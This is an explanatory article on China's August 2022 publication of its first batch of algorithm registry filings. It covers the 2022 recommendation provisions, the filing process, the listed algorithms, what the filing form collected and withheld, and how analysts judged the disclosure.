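# China's first public disclosure of algorithm registry filings, August 2022

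## The filing rule and its purpose, 2021 to July 2022

On 12 August 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published a table of 30 algorithms that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other companies were using in their products. Linklaters' *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed* puts the number of companies at 24. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Algorithm List in the Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* records that each entry had a brief description. The companies had submitted the information under a regulation on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022.

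A recommendation algorithm is a program that decides which items a service shows a user, and in what order. A video app, for example, records what someone watches, likes and skips, uses that record to estimate which other clips they would watch, and shows them those. In Chinese law, the term also covers search engines, charts of trending topics and the software that assigns couriers to food orders.

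The CAC dates from 2014. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it as part of the Communist Party's bureaucracy that also has a government identity. Its main work has always been controlling online content. It took on cybersecurity and data policy later, through a series of bureaucratic reorganisations.

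### From a news app to a regulation

Sheehan traces the regulation to a dispute over Toutiao, a ByteDance app that used software to choose its stories and had become China's most popular news app by 2016. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine in December 2016 that the app needed no editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, replied the same month that an age of algorithms needed editors even more. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. In Sheehan's reading, the Party had always been able to hold some person responsible for featuring a story, but there was no such person when an algorithm made the choice. He infers the motive from state media and the sequence of punishments, since most of the drafting happened in private, but later official documents fit his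 account well.

In a December 2019 regulation, the CAC told platforms to use personalisation to promote approved content, though recommendation was a side issue. A year later the Party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms on its list of internet matters that needed legal rules by 2025. In early August 2021 the Party's Publicity Department and other agencies issued guidelines on arts and culture criticism that also called for control of algorithmic recommendation to stop "erroneous content", according to Caixin's *Algorithms in the Crosshairs as Authorities Issue New Commentary Guidelines* (2021).

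The CAC's draft regulation, released on 27 August 2021, already included the filing duty. DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, published it in English as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). On 17 September, nine Party and government bodies, including the CAC, signed guiding opinions, available in English as DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021). The opinions set a goal of building a full system of algorithm governance in about three years, which Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021) announced on 29 September. Their ninth point called for a filing system with a clear scope, and for officials to publish the state of filings and accept public scrutiny. Given the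 dates, the opinions gave wider backing to a tool that the CAC had already drafted.

The origin of the registry idea is less certain. Sheehan found a public proposal from 2016, in which the legal scholar Liu Deliang argued that without a registry nobody could tell whether the search company Baidu had altered its results for profit. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's algorithm directory. Unlike the Chinese registry, which covers companies, that directory covers algorithms used by the city's own agencies.

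The final text is dated 31 December 2021, and the CAC announced it on 4 January 2022, as reported in Xinhua's *China to implement new regulation on algorithm recommendation services* (2022). Its full name is the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the 2022 provisions). The industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator also signed it. A new article against monopolistic uses of algorithms probably came from the market regulator, which was then pursuing the large platforms. Reuters' *China regulator says Alibaba, Tencent have submitted app algorithm details* (2022) places the rules within that broader crackdown on technology companies.

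The final rule weakened some of the draft's protections for users. The summary of changes in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) lists the removal of a ban on discriminatory or biased user tags, the labels that a platform attaches to a person's profile. The draft also gave users the right to demand an explanation and a remedy when an algorithm seriously affected their interests. The final version requires the company to explain itself and bear liability "according to the law", but drops the user's right to demand a remedy.

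### The harms and the duties

The CAC gave its reasons in a set of questions and answers, which the Shandong newspaper Qilu Evening News (齐鲁晚报) reprinted in *四部门联合发布《互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定》，3月1日起施行* (2022). The CAC named algorithmic discrimination, induced addiction and "big data killing the familiar", the Chinese phrase for charging regular customers more than new ones. It said such practices disturbed the order of communication, markets and society, and threatened "ideological security", social fairness and the rights of internet users. The guiding opinions of September had listed the same threats in the same order, with ideology first. China Daily's *Regulators clamp down on platform misdeeds* (2026) reports new measures against the pricing practice in January 2026.

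Much of the 2022 provisions concerns content. Platforms must promote "mainstream value orientations" and place suitable material on front pages and in trending-search lists. Other articles protect users, including three that are relevant to the filings.

Article 16 requires a company to tell users that it is recommending things to them, and to publicise the basic principles, purpose and main workings of the algorithm. Article 17 requires it to offer either a version that does not use personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendation off. If a user switches recommendation off, the company must stop it at once. The company must also let users choose or delete the tags that describe them. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese commentary from March 2022 published in translation by CSIS, called the provisions a world first.

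Article 20 covers workers who get their tasks from an algorithm. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described couriers who ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet delivery times set by software at Meituan and Ele.me, which together held 98 per cent of the food-delivery market. The article caused an outcry, and in July 2021 seven agencies told delivery platforms to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a moderate one. Advisers who worked on the CAC's draft told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article had prompted its clause on workers. The final version requires platforms to protect workers' pay and rest and to improve the algorithms that govern orders, wages, hours and rewards, but it sets no figure for any of these.

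### Five categories of algorithm

Article 2 lists five types of algorithm without defining them, and leaves the list open with the words "and other such". The descriptions below are based on how companies applied the labels in their first filings, and the examples come from a copy of the CAC's table, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022).

| Category | What the algorithm does | Example |
|---|---|---|
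| Generation and synthesis | Creates or alters text, sound, images or video | Kuaishou changes the style of photos and clips that users upload |
| Personalised push | Picks items for one user from that user's data | Taobao suggests goods from a shopper's past visits and searches |
| Ranking and selection | Chooses items and puts them in order | Weibo ranks trending topics by how much people search, discuss and share them |
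| Search and filtering | Finds matching items, or screens items out | 360 Search finds web pages for a typed query |
| Dispatch and decision | Assigns tasks and estimates times | Meituan matches couriers to orders and predicts the delivery time |

Of the types of algorithm Article 2 covers, only personalised push is a recommendation algorithm in the everyday sense. That breadth is why the registry includes both a courier-dispatch system and a news feed.

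### What filing means

Filing (*beian* in Chinese) means putting information on record with an authority. China has long used it for construction projects, published books and the colour of cars. The CAC set up a filing system for blockchain services in 2019.

A filing is usually contrasted with a licence, as in the State Council's 2018 notice on cutting business permits, *国务院关于在全国推开“证照分离”改革的通知*. Under the notice, a business that needs a licence must hold it before starting, but where officials replace an approval with a filing, the business may start as soon as it has submitted its materials, without any department's approval. The notice moved the first import of ordinary cosmetics, among other activities, from approval to filing.

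Internet law had already blurred this contrast, however. Article 4 of the older Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services, quoted in WeChat's *Policy and Regulation Basis*, requires commercial services to get a licence and non-commercial ones to file, and forbids either to operate without doing so. A non-commercial website must therefore file before going online. How much control an authority has depends on when a company must file and on what grounds officials may refuse, so the word *beian* alone does not settle it.

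### Article 24, step by step

On both points the 2022 provisions are light. Articles 24 to 26 set out this sequence:

1. The company starts the service.
2. Within ten working days it reports through the CAC's online system, the algorithm registry. It gives its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. The article ends with "and other such information", which left room for the longer filing form that the CAC went on to use.
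3. The CAC or its provincial counterpart has 30 working days from receipt. If the materials are complete, it must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the matter. If they are incomplete, it must refuse and tell the company why within the same period.
4. The company displays the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information.
5. It reports any change within ten working days, and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

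Under the text, companies therefore file after launch and don't need prior approval. Article 25 allows officials to refuse a filing only if the paperwork is incomplete, not because they object to the algorithm. Their power over substance comes from Article 28, which allows regulators to assess and inspect a service and order the company to correct problems by a deadline.

The duty falls only on providers with "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capability", meaning those that can sway what people think or bring them to act together. The provisions do not define the phrase or set a user threshold for it. The CAC had already used it in a 2018 document on security assessments for internet services. The same test also triggers a security assessment under Article 27, as ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* points out.

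It is unclear whether the filing test applies to the service or to the provider. DigiChina's translation of Article 24 applies it to the service, while ChinaTalk's translation of the same words in Article 27 applies it to the provider. If it applies to the provider, a large platform would have to file every recommendation algorithm it runs, including those with no bearing on public opinion. Article 23, on grading algorithms by risk, refers to the public opinion properties of the service, which favours applying the test to the service. Neither reading closely fits the official list of harms, because the test might not cover an algorithm that overcharges regular customers or rushes couriers but doesn't affect public opinion. Sheehan reports that many companies were at first unsure what they had to file, and the first batch ranged from search engines to an app with parenting tips.

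The penalties for failing to file are modest. Under Article 31, a company that does not file or does not display its filing number receives a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, regulators suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, at most about US$16,000 at the time. The draft had capped the fine at 30,000 yuan. Under Article 33, a company that obtains a filing with false materials or by hiding facts loses it, and in serious cases faces the same suspension and fine. The Chinese text, Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), also applies Article 31 to breaches of the off-switch rule, but it sets no fine for breaches of the articles on workers and unfair pricing, which Article 32 leaves to other laws.

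### The spring 2022 campaign

The algorithm registry opened on 1 March 2022, the day the provisions took effect. Taobao, WeChat and other big services had already been running for years, and the provisions set no separate filing deadline for them.

On 8 April the CAC ordered its provincial offices to begin an enforcement campaign lasting until early December. The order, published in English by DigiChina as *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022), required companies to check their algorithms against the provisions and correct any problems. Joint teams led by the CAC would inspect some of them on site, focusing on large platforms with strong public opinion properties or social mobilisation capability. Local officials also had to explain the scope and requirements of filing to companies and press them to file promptly. The big platforms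 prepared their first filings while inspectors were checking the same algorithms, which gave them a stronger reason to comply than a fine of 100,000 yuan did.

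## What the list of 12 August 2022 said

The table that the CAC published on 12 August has 30 rows, one for each algorithm. Its columns give a serial number, the algorithm's name and category, the company, the products that use the algorithm, its main use and its filing number. The last column, for remarks, is empty. The technology newsletter Interconnected copied the table from the CAC's announcement into a public document, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）*. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), a comparison of the Chinese and British registers, says that the CAC issued later batches as Word files too, without an online search tool.

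The 30 entries fall into the five legal categories as follows.

| Category | Entries | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised push | 17 | NetEase News, Yidian, Phoenix News, Zhaopin, Weibo, Youku, Kuaishou, Sina News, Douyin, Xiaomi Browser, Liepin, Qinbaobao, Taobao, Hisense smart TVs, Suning, Futu, WeChat |
| Search and filtering | 4 | NetEase search, 360 Search, Baidu search, Baidu content safety |
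| Ranking and selection | 4 | Weibo trending topics, Baidu trending topics, Tmall product charts, Tencent News |
| Dispatch and decision | 3 | Meituan, Fengniao, Cainiao |
| Generation and synthesis | 2 | Kuaishou, DingTalk |

Linklaters counted 37 apps, 11 websites and 4 mini programs, which are small apps that run inside a larger one. It counted a product once for each algorithm the product uses, so Weibo's app appears twice, for its trending chart and its feed. Counting each product only once gives 33 apps, 9 websites and 3 mini programs. These totals are too low, because one of Baidu's entries ends its list of products with "and others".

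The 24 companies were separate legal entities, but some belonged to the same group. Six were part of Alibaba's: Taobao, Tmall, DingTalk, the logistics firm Cainiao, the video site Youku and the operator of Ele.me. Baidu had three entries on the list, and NetEase, Weibo, Kuaishou and Tencent had two each. The other 19 companies had one each.

### What the entries describe

Only the "main use" column explains what each algorithm does, usually in one sentence. Sixteen of the 17 personalised-push entries contain the phrase "may be interested in" to describe what the algorithm recommends to users. The uniform wording suggests that the companies used a template or that officials edited the text.

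ByteDance filed once for three apps, Douyin, Xigua Video and Toutiao. The algorithm uses clicks, viewing time, likes, comments, shares and "dislike" taps to recommend articles, videos, goods and services. Toutiao, whose lack of an editor-in-chief had set off the dispute with the Party in 2016, appears third in an entry under Douyin's name. It is unclear from the entry whether the three apps run the same software or ByteDance grouped similar systems together.

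Kuaishou, Douyin's main rival, made separate filings for its video feed and its tool for altering users' photos and clips. The feed combines a user's viewing history, recent interests and long-term interests with what is currently popular. WeChat appears only for Top Stories, a reading feed that relies on browsing records, the public accounts a user follows and what the user is reading. Taobao's entry covers the home page, a browsing section and the page shoppers see after they pay.

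Some entries concern decisions with larger consequences for people. Liepin, a recruitment site, uses one algorithm to recommend jobs to applicants and applicants to employers. A recruiter may never see an applicant whom the algorithm ranks low. The entry mentions only "matching" between candidate and post, without naming the characteristics used to match them.

The three dispatch entries all cover deliveries. Cainiao predicts when a parcel will arrive. Meituan estimates an order's delivery time and matches the order to a courier. Fengniao, the delivery service of Ele.me, considers all the orders and couriers in an area and gives each order to a courier who has time to spare and is going the same way. None of the entries explains how much time the software allows a courier, although complaints about this had brought delivery algorithms into the 2022 provisions.

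Bloomberg's report on the list, published in the Taipei Times (2022), says Meituan matches orders to couriers by their downtime and route. In the CAC's table, that description belongs to Fengniao. Bloomberg may have mixed up the two rivals or used Meituan's separate public statement, which could contain similar wording.

Baidu's third entry is a filter that checks what users post on the company's news service, encyclopedia and forums for illegal content and deals with what it finds. It is the only one of the 30 whose stated purpose is to police content. Its category, "search and filtering", also includes ordinary web search.

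The entry for Tencent News covers the app's top-stories section. The algorithm selects "high-quality" news and ranks it through "intervention strategies", a term the table does not define. Unlike the other three ranking entries, Tencent's does not mention user data. Tmall, for instance, ranks products by clicks, additions to the shopping basket and sales, and calls the result "objective".

Tencent's "intervention" more likely means editorial control, by people or by rules that people set, than something harmless and technical. Article 12 of the 2022 provisions does encourage companies to use "scattering interventions", which means spacing out similar items so that they do not crowd a feed. But spacing alone cannot decide which story comes first, and Tencent gives no basis for ranking except intervention. Editorial control would also fit the platforms' legal duty to put approved material on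 their front pages.

### How to read a filing number

Each entry has a 21-digit number, which Reuters called a classification number. The table comes without a key, but the entries show a pattern. Douyin's number, 110108823483902220017, appears to break down like this:

| Digits | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|
| 110108 | Place: the official code for Haidian, a district of Beijing |
| 82348390 | Company: ByteDance |
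| 2 | Category: personalised push |
| 22 | Year: 2022 |
| 0017 | Unclear |

This reading is an inference. The digits taken to identify the company are the same in every filing by any company with more than one entry. The category digit runs from 1 for generation to 5 for dispatch, in the order Article 2 lists the categories, and this numbering fits all 30 entries. The last four digits are harder to explain. All 30 are odd numbers between 11 and 27, so they do not look like a simple count of filings.

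The list alone cannot confirm that these digits stand for the year, because every number on it has 22 in that position. A later notice from Youku, *优酷算法推荐服务公示*, supports this reading. It repeats the number from the August 2022 list for the site's recommendation algorithm and adds a filing for a chatbot that uses a large language model, with 24 in place of 22. The notice also contains an exception to the category code. Youku's content filter is labelled "search and filtering", but its number has the digit for dispatch.

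If the place codes are right, 18 of the 30 filings came from Beijing, five from Hangzhou, four from Shenzhen and one each from Tianjin, Shanghai and Qingdao. The rows are in order of filing number, except that Weibo's two are reversed, so the order doesn't show when a company filed or how important the CAC considered its algorithm.

### The one-page public statements

The registry's website also carried a longer public statement for each algorithm. The company writes this statement, which is one of four main documents in a filing, according to a Guangzhou city government guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The statements usually filled one page under six short headings, according to *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022). Youku's notice has headings for an algorithm's basic principles, operating mechanism, field of use and purpose, which closely follow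 the wording of Article 16.

Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* gives Douyin's statement in English. The statement includes data about the user's device and location, which the list leaves out. It also adds searches, downloads, follows and purchases to the behaviour listed.

According to the statement, the software first picks items the user may like from a pool of candidates. A deep-learning model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of past data, then estimates how likely the user is to interact with each item. Douyin adjusts the selection through "sorting, scattering, intervention" and other mechanisms before showing it to the user. The user's response goes back into the model, which updates its profile of the user and changes later recommendations.

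Douyin also describes a mechanism called "interest exploration", which is meant to prevent an "information cocoon", the Chinese term for a feed so narrow that people see only what they already like. Each round of recommendations includes some material from categories the user has not often watched, plus one random item.

The statement shows that predicted interaction is central to the feed and that Douyin can override the prediction. It does not reveal how likes are weighted against comments, what share of the feed is unfamiliar material, or who decides on an intervention. Depending on that share, "interest exploration" could change a feed visibly or hardly at all. TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025) reports that Douyin opened a website in March 2025 explaining how its algorithm predicts behaviour.

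Other statements gave more detail than the list. According to the August list, Youku's recommendations rely on a user's "basic information" and history. Youku's notice specifies sex, age and region, and discloses that the company also uses its predictions to show material, including commercial messages, in other companies' apps. Its content-filtering software decides clear cases alone and passes uncertain ones to human reviewers. The notice includes a 2024 filing, so Youku may have changed the wording after 2022.

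#### Weibo's formula

Weibo's trending chart, known as "hot search", influences what millions of people in China talk about on a given day. The public statement, which Sheehan and Du quote, goes further than the list entry and gives a formula:

popularity = (search + discussion + dissemination) × interaction coefficient

In an invented example of what the coefficient can do, topic A scores 100 for search, 50 for discussion and 50 for dissemination. Topic B scores lower on all three, at 80, 40 and 40.

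| Topic | Sum | Result if both coefficients are 1 | Result if A has 0.9 and B has 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 200 | 180 |
| B | 160 | 160 | 192 |

With equal coefficients, A leads 200 to 160. With coefficients of 0.9 for A and 1.2 for B, B leads 192 to 180. B overtakes A when its coefficient is more than 1.25 times A's, because 200 divided by 160 is 1.25.

The formula does not show how Weibo determines the coefficient or whether staff can adjust it by hand. The coefficient's name suggests that it measures how often people who see a topic respond to it, in which case the chart would favour topics that provoke a reaction. The formula also does not define the units of the three scores. Without these details, even someone with full figures for searches, posts and shares could not use the formula to predict the chart.

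Youku's short description of its own trending chart is more exact than Weibo's. Youku takes the search terms of the previous calendar day, sorts them by number of searches and shows the top 30, so anyone with the search counts could check the result. Weibo's chart may be more complicated, since it has to respond to events within minutes, but Weibo could still have explained in a sentence what goes into the coefficient.

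### Who was missing

Interconnected found several absences that were hard to explain given the companies that were listed. Didi and other ride-hailing services were missing, although they assign drivers much as Meituan assigns couriers. JD and Pinduoduo were missing, although Taobao, Tmall and Suning had filed. Bilibili, a video site that competes with Youku, and Zhihu, a popular question-and-answer site, were also missing.

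The list also left out some products of companies that had other entries. Kuaishou had an entry for its visual effects, but ByteDance had none for the similar effects in Douyin. Interconnected took this as a sign that the two companies had different attitudes to regulators. Alibaba's workplace app DingTalk was on the list, but the competing products from Tencent and ByteDance were not.

Timing is a simpler explanation for at least some of the gaps. The August table was only the first batch. The CAC planned to update the list continually, according to Digital Policy Alert. Youku's notice includes three more filings, for search, ranking and content safety, that are not in the August table. Their numbers contain 22, apparently for 2022. If that reading is right, Youku had registered these algorithms, or at least begun to file them, by the end of 2022. A filing's absence from the August table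 is therefore weak evidence that a company was holding back.

### Why a stock app filed

It is also unclear why some companies were on the list. Because the filing duty depends on a test about public opinion, Linklaters expected mostly news and other content services. But nine of the 30 entries concern jobs, shopping, deliveries or, in DingTalk's case, turning voice messages into text. Futu's stock-trading app is a borderline case because its algorithm recommends financial articles.

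Linklaters offered two explanations. Companies may have filed more than they had to, to show obedience, or provincial offices of the CAC may have interpreted the test broadly when companies asked whether to file. Linklaters could not tell whether the law required Futu to file or Futu was being careful.

Interconnected's view of DingTalk supports the idea that some companies were eager to file. It argued that Alibaba did more than it had to because it wanted good relations with regulators, which would help it sell cloud services to government. The motive is a guess, but DingTalk was the only workplace software on the list, and speech-to-text is unlikely to threaten public opinion.

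The evidence that officials read the filing requirement broadly is stronger. The CAC's provincial offices had been under orders since April 2022 to press companies to file. The nine unexpected entries came from five cities (Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen), so one unusually strict local office could not have produced them all. Dispatch algorithms have their own digit in the filing numbers, which suggests that the CAC expected to receive filings for them.

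The CAC's 2018 rules on security assessments make the breadth less surprising. Wang Yuwei (王渝伟) and Yang Xinru (杨欣如), in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, an article for the Chinese law firm Guantao, point out that the rules include chat rooms, messaging groups, short video, live streaming, information sharing and mini programs among their examples of services that meet the test. A service with such a function attached also qualifies. DingTalk's speech-to-text tool works inside a messaging service, so it could qualify on that ground even though the tool itself spreads no opinions. It is harder to see how an app that only sends couriers to addresses would qualify.

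The two lawyers advise companies to assume that almost any service offering information to the public may fall under the test. Pi and colleagues found that the CAC's requirement covers all public-facing AI services in practice. Both accounts draw on practice after August 2022, once generative AI had brought many more companies into the system, so they do not show whether Futu and DingTalk filed because they were told to or out of caution.

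## What was withheld, and the first judgements, August to December 2022

Foreign headlines about the August list suggested that China's internet companies had given their algorithms to the state. The BBC's headline, which the newsletter Pekingnology reproduced that week, was "Chinese internet giants hand algorithm data to government". Bloomberg's report, which the South African site TechCentral republished in full, warned that the filings might compromise corporate secrets. It added that nobody knew how much of their software the companies had shown regulators in private.

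The best evidence is the registry's user manual, which the CAC published in February 2022, shortly before the system opened. It contains screenshots of the online form, which Pekingnology went through field by field in August. Sheehan and Du published their own reading in December. Neither account describes any field for source code.

### The fields in the form

The table follows Pekingnology's account of the form. The last column compares it with the August list and the one-page public statements.

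| Part of the form | What the company supplied | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Name, registration number, address, licence, monthly active users | Name |
| Product | Name, type of service and customer, real-name registration, any earlier government approval, a description of each function | Name |
| Algorithm: basic features | Name, type, launch date, version number, field of use | Name, type and main use |
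| Uploaded files | Self-assessment report and proposed public statement | Public statement |
| Algorithm: data | Kind of input data, and whether it includes biometric or identity information | Not published |
| Algorithm: model | Names and short descriptions of training data sets | Not published |
| Algorithm: strategy | Not shown in the manual | Not published |
| Algorithm: risk and prevention | Not shown in the manual | Not published |

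The Chinese law firm Han Kun makes the same distinction between public and private material in *探析生成式 AI 系列（一）* (2023). It also mentions an unpublished document on how the company manages algorithm security, which Pekingnology does not mention. The CAC may have added it after August, or Pekingnology may have left it out.

Most of the fields left little room for explanation. Companies had 500 characters to describe a function of the product and 200 to describe the algorithm. To indicate the setting in which they used the algorithm, they chose from a menu.

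The main item the CAC withheld was the self-assessment report, which could be a file of up to 20 megabytes. Sheehan and Du could not tell how the CAC defined security or whether it expected a few pages or a thorough study. Given the regulation's emphasis on content, they thought the reports might deal with control of public expression. Other possible topics they considered were misuse of generative AI and attacks meant to trick a model. Templates that surfaced later provided some of the missing information.

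The company wrote this report about itself. Article 27 of the 2022 provisions also requires a security assessment, but Han Kun reported in February 2023, after consulting regulators, that this assessment still had no detailed procedure or official channel. In early filings, the CAC therefore received a company's own opinion of its algorithm, and officials could check that opinion only by asking questions or inspecting the service.

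The questions about personal data may have been much narrower than Sheehan and Du suggest when they describe them as covering "biometric or other personal information". In Pekingnology's translation, the company answered yes or no on whether its input data included biometric information, such as faces or voices, and whether it included identity information.

A later version of the form is evidence for the narrow wording. Zhong Lun Law Firm's *Deciphering The AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part I)* (2023) reproduces the questions for algorithms that generate content. They include the same two questions about biometric and identity information, plus a separate one about whether the training data involve personal information. If the 2022 form had only the first two, a company running a video feed based on viewing history could perhaps have answered "no" to both, although viewing history is personal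 information.

### Did companies have to name their training data?

The two readings of the manual conflict on whether companies had to disclose their training data. Sheehan and Du write that companies had to list each open-source and self-built data set used to train the model, along with its source, and they count this among the significant requirements that the public filings had not revealed. Pekingnology describes the whole section as optional. Bloomberg's report supports Sheehan and Du's reading, since it includes training data sources among the things companies "must" submit.

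Pekingnology's account is more specific on this point, and a summary of the form could easily miss that a section was optional. But the CAC may have revised the form between August and December, and officials may have pressed companies to complete optional fields. The published accounts do not resolve this.

If Pekingnology is right that the field was optional, a blank would not have made a filing incomplete, and officials would have had no legal ground to refuse it. A company could therefore withhold the most informative item on the visible form and still receive its number. Even a completed field might reveal little, because a platform's most valuable training data are usually its own users' records, and a name and brief description would not show what those records contain.

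### The two missing pages

The manual gives only the titles of the pages on "strategy" and on "risk and prevention". Pekingnology looked for clues in the CAC's other documents. Article 12 of the provisions uses the word "strategy" for measures such as giving some content less weight. For "risk", Pekingnology turned to the harms the CAC had named when it announced the provisions. The missing pages may have asked about these measures and harms, but that is a guess based on the wording.

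The 2023 form is firmer evidence of the style of the questions. According to Zhong Lun, the strategy page for generative algorithms consisted of three yes-or-no questions, on whether the company processed its training data, what users typed in, and the results. The risk page had a question on whether the company labelled generated content, menus of methods for protecting user data, refuting false information and dealing with harmful content, and a box for an explanation of up to 200 words.

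The form still had the same four headings late that year, according to the *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)* from CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry. The questions for a news feed or a courier-dispatch system in 2022 must have been different, because questions about labelling generated content would not apply to them. But if the CAC designed those pages in the same way, it received ticked boxes and a short paragraph on each algorithm's strategy and risks.

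### Code and trade secrets

Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, called the announcement "monumental". As far as he knew, no major regulator had previously gained access to the algorithms behind products in its jurisdiction. In a *Fortune* newsletter, *China’s Big Tech built some of the world’s most powerful algorithms*, McGregor (2022) called the publication unprecedented and an escalation of Beijing's campaign against large technology companies.

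Zhai Wei, a competition-law scholar at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai, gave some support to the worry about secrets. He told Bloomberg that the companies had certainly given the CAC much more detail than it published, including some business secrets. Even without seeing any code, a competitor could use such material to learn, for example, which data a rival considers worth training on or when the rival's staff override the software. Bloomberg contrasted China with the United States, where Meta and Google had successfully argued that their algorithms were business secrets.

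But Xu's claim of access to the algorithms themselves goes beyond what the form could provide. The form collected descriptions, menu choices and documents. A 20-megabyte report could contain extracts of code but would be far too small to hold the trained model behind a feed like Douyin's. Sheehan and Du concluded that the registry did not appear to give the government direct access to algorithms or code, and added that further reporting supported this. Han Kun likewise told companies they did not have to disclose core commercial and technical secrets.

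The trade-secret worry therefore depends on whether officials would protect the unpublished part of a filing. Liu Tianlong, a law student at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, notes in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025) that the provisions require regulators to keep trade secrets confidential. He also found that companies largely decide what to publish, so publication posed little danger to them. A leak from the CAC remained possible, but it would have exposed a company's description of its system and perhaps the names of some data sets.

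Officials could still have seen code by another route, since the enforcement campaign that began in the spring included on-site inspections. Kendra Schaefer, head of China technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, told McGregor that how much access to code the CAC would get was "a big question mark". The manual largely resolves that question for the filings, but it remained open for the inspections.

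### From Douyin to TikTok

TikTok, ByteDance's video app for users outside China, did not have to file with the CAC. But Xu also argued that ByteDance uses the same recommendation software across its apps, so a regulator with information on Douyin's algorithm "effectively has TikTok's algorithm as well". He thought this could damage TikTok's prospects in the United States, where its reputation was already declining.

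There is good evidence that ByteDance's apps shared technology. A person familiar with the matter told TechNode (2019) that one recommendation system supported everything from the company's news app to its short-video apps. ByteDance's single filing for Douyin and two other apps also suggests this.

The argument is weak where it moves from having information about an algorithm to having the algorithm itself. The CAC could not use the form to run, copy or alter Douyin's feed, so it could not do those things to TikTok's either. In the Chinese version of his post, Xu is more cautious and writes that reviewing Douyin's algorithm would, in theory, show the CAC how TikTok's works.

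Douyin and TikTok would have different feeds even if they shared software, because a recommendation model learns from its users' behaviour and the two apps have different users and videos. Pekingnology assumed that the apps had diverged greatly by 2022, though their basic logic might still be similar.

That basic logic was already known. In January 2018, under pressure from regulators and state media, ByteDance held a meeting at which its algorithm architect, Cao Huanhuan, explained the principles of the system behind Toutiao and many of its other apps. The filing may have added details about data and safety measures, but the CAC did not need it to understand in outline how ByteDance's recommendations worked.

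American fears about TikTok also concerned Beijing's influence over its content. A government with legal power over ByteDance could press it to promote or suppress a subject without a filing or any knowledge of how the software works. Semafor's 2024 report on a new Chinese campaign, *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies’ use of algorithms*, still connected the 2022 rules with Beijing's potential influence over the algorithms in ByteDance's apps. That concern would have existed without the registry, which gave the CAC a description of Douyin but no new means of controlling TikTok.

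### What the public text was worth

The CAC had done something new in publishing a national list of algorithms that private companies used. Schaefer told McGregor that she knew of no other country with a public list of "every piece of code" that manages people's online decisions, but her wording overstates what the CAC published, since the list covered only 30 algorithms and contained no code. Sheehan and Du considered the closest parallel to be the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires transparency and audits of recommendation algorithms. At the end of 2022, it was not yet clear what kind of transparency the Act would produce.

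Sheehan and Du called the public statements "almost completely devoid of meaningful detail". They argued that someone who knew nothing about Weibo's trending chart could more or less have guessed its published formula. If the CAC had received only this text, it would have learned nothing useful about how companies trained their algorithms or how the algorithms might perform.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, similarly found that the published information was not much different from what Facebook already said about its feed and YouTube about its recommendations. On this view, the Chinese state had compelled companies to publish much the same information that American companies published voluntarily.

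The criticism is fair for Weibo and most entries on the list, but less fair for Youku's exact rule for its trending chart or Douyin's admission that it uses location data and adjusts results by "intervention". The filings also differ in legal status from Facebook's explanation, which Facebook can rewrite or remove as it likes. A Chinese company can lose its filing for submitting false materials, but this threat is weak when the text is vague, because a vague statement is hard to prove false.

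The Internet Governance Project was more concerned about what the public could not see. It wrote that the CAC held more detailed data and could intervene from above with a great deal of discretion. The CAC had promised to stop companies from manipulating search results, but the group noted that the Chinese state's own management of public opinion depends on such manipulation. It therefore doubted that a regulator would be a better editor than a business. Schaefer judged that half of the rules advanced consumer rights in a forward-looking way and half tightened control of content.

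### A basis for further demands

Sheehan and Du assessed the filings more favourably, as a starting point for enforcement. Before the registry, they wrote, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". Now officials had an outline of the country's influential algorithms, could see where information was missing and could demand more.

The form's design suits this purpose. CAICT explains that the filing number belongs to the algorithm, and the company links the algorithm to every product and function that uses it. If couriers complain about Meituan's delivery times, for example, officials can look up the dispatch algorithm, identify the company responsible and read what it told them about risks. They can then ask for details the filing leaves out, such as how the software calculates the time allowed for a delivery.

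Zhai said the CAC required only basic information for now but might seek more when it investigated alleged data violations. Ding Mengdan, a lawyer at Yingke's Hangzhou office, took the list's publication as a sign that implementation was going smoothly.

Sheehan and Du supported their forecast with a comparison to China's early attempts to control the internet and social media, which many observers had considered clumsy and futile. Officials gradually learned how the technology and the industry worked, and tightened the rules until they had the control they wanted. The precedent shows that regulation can improve after a poor start, but algorithms may be harder to control than websites and posts, which officials can read for themselves.

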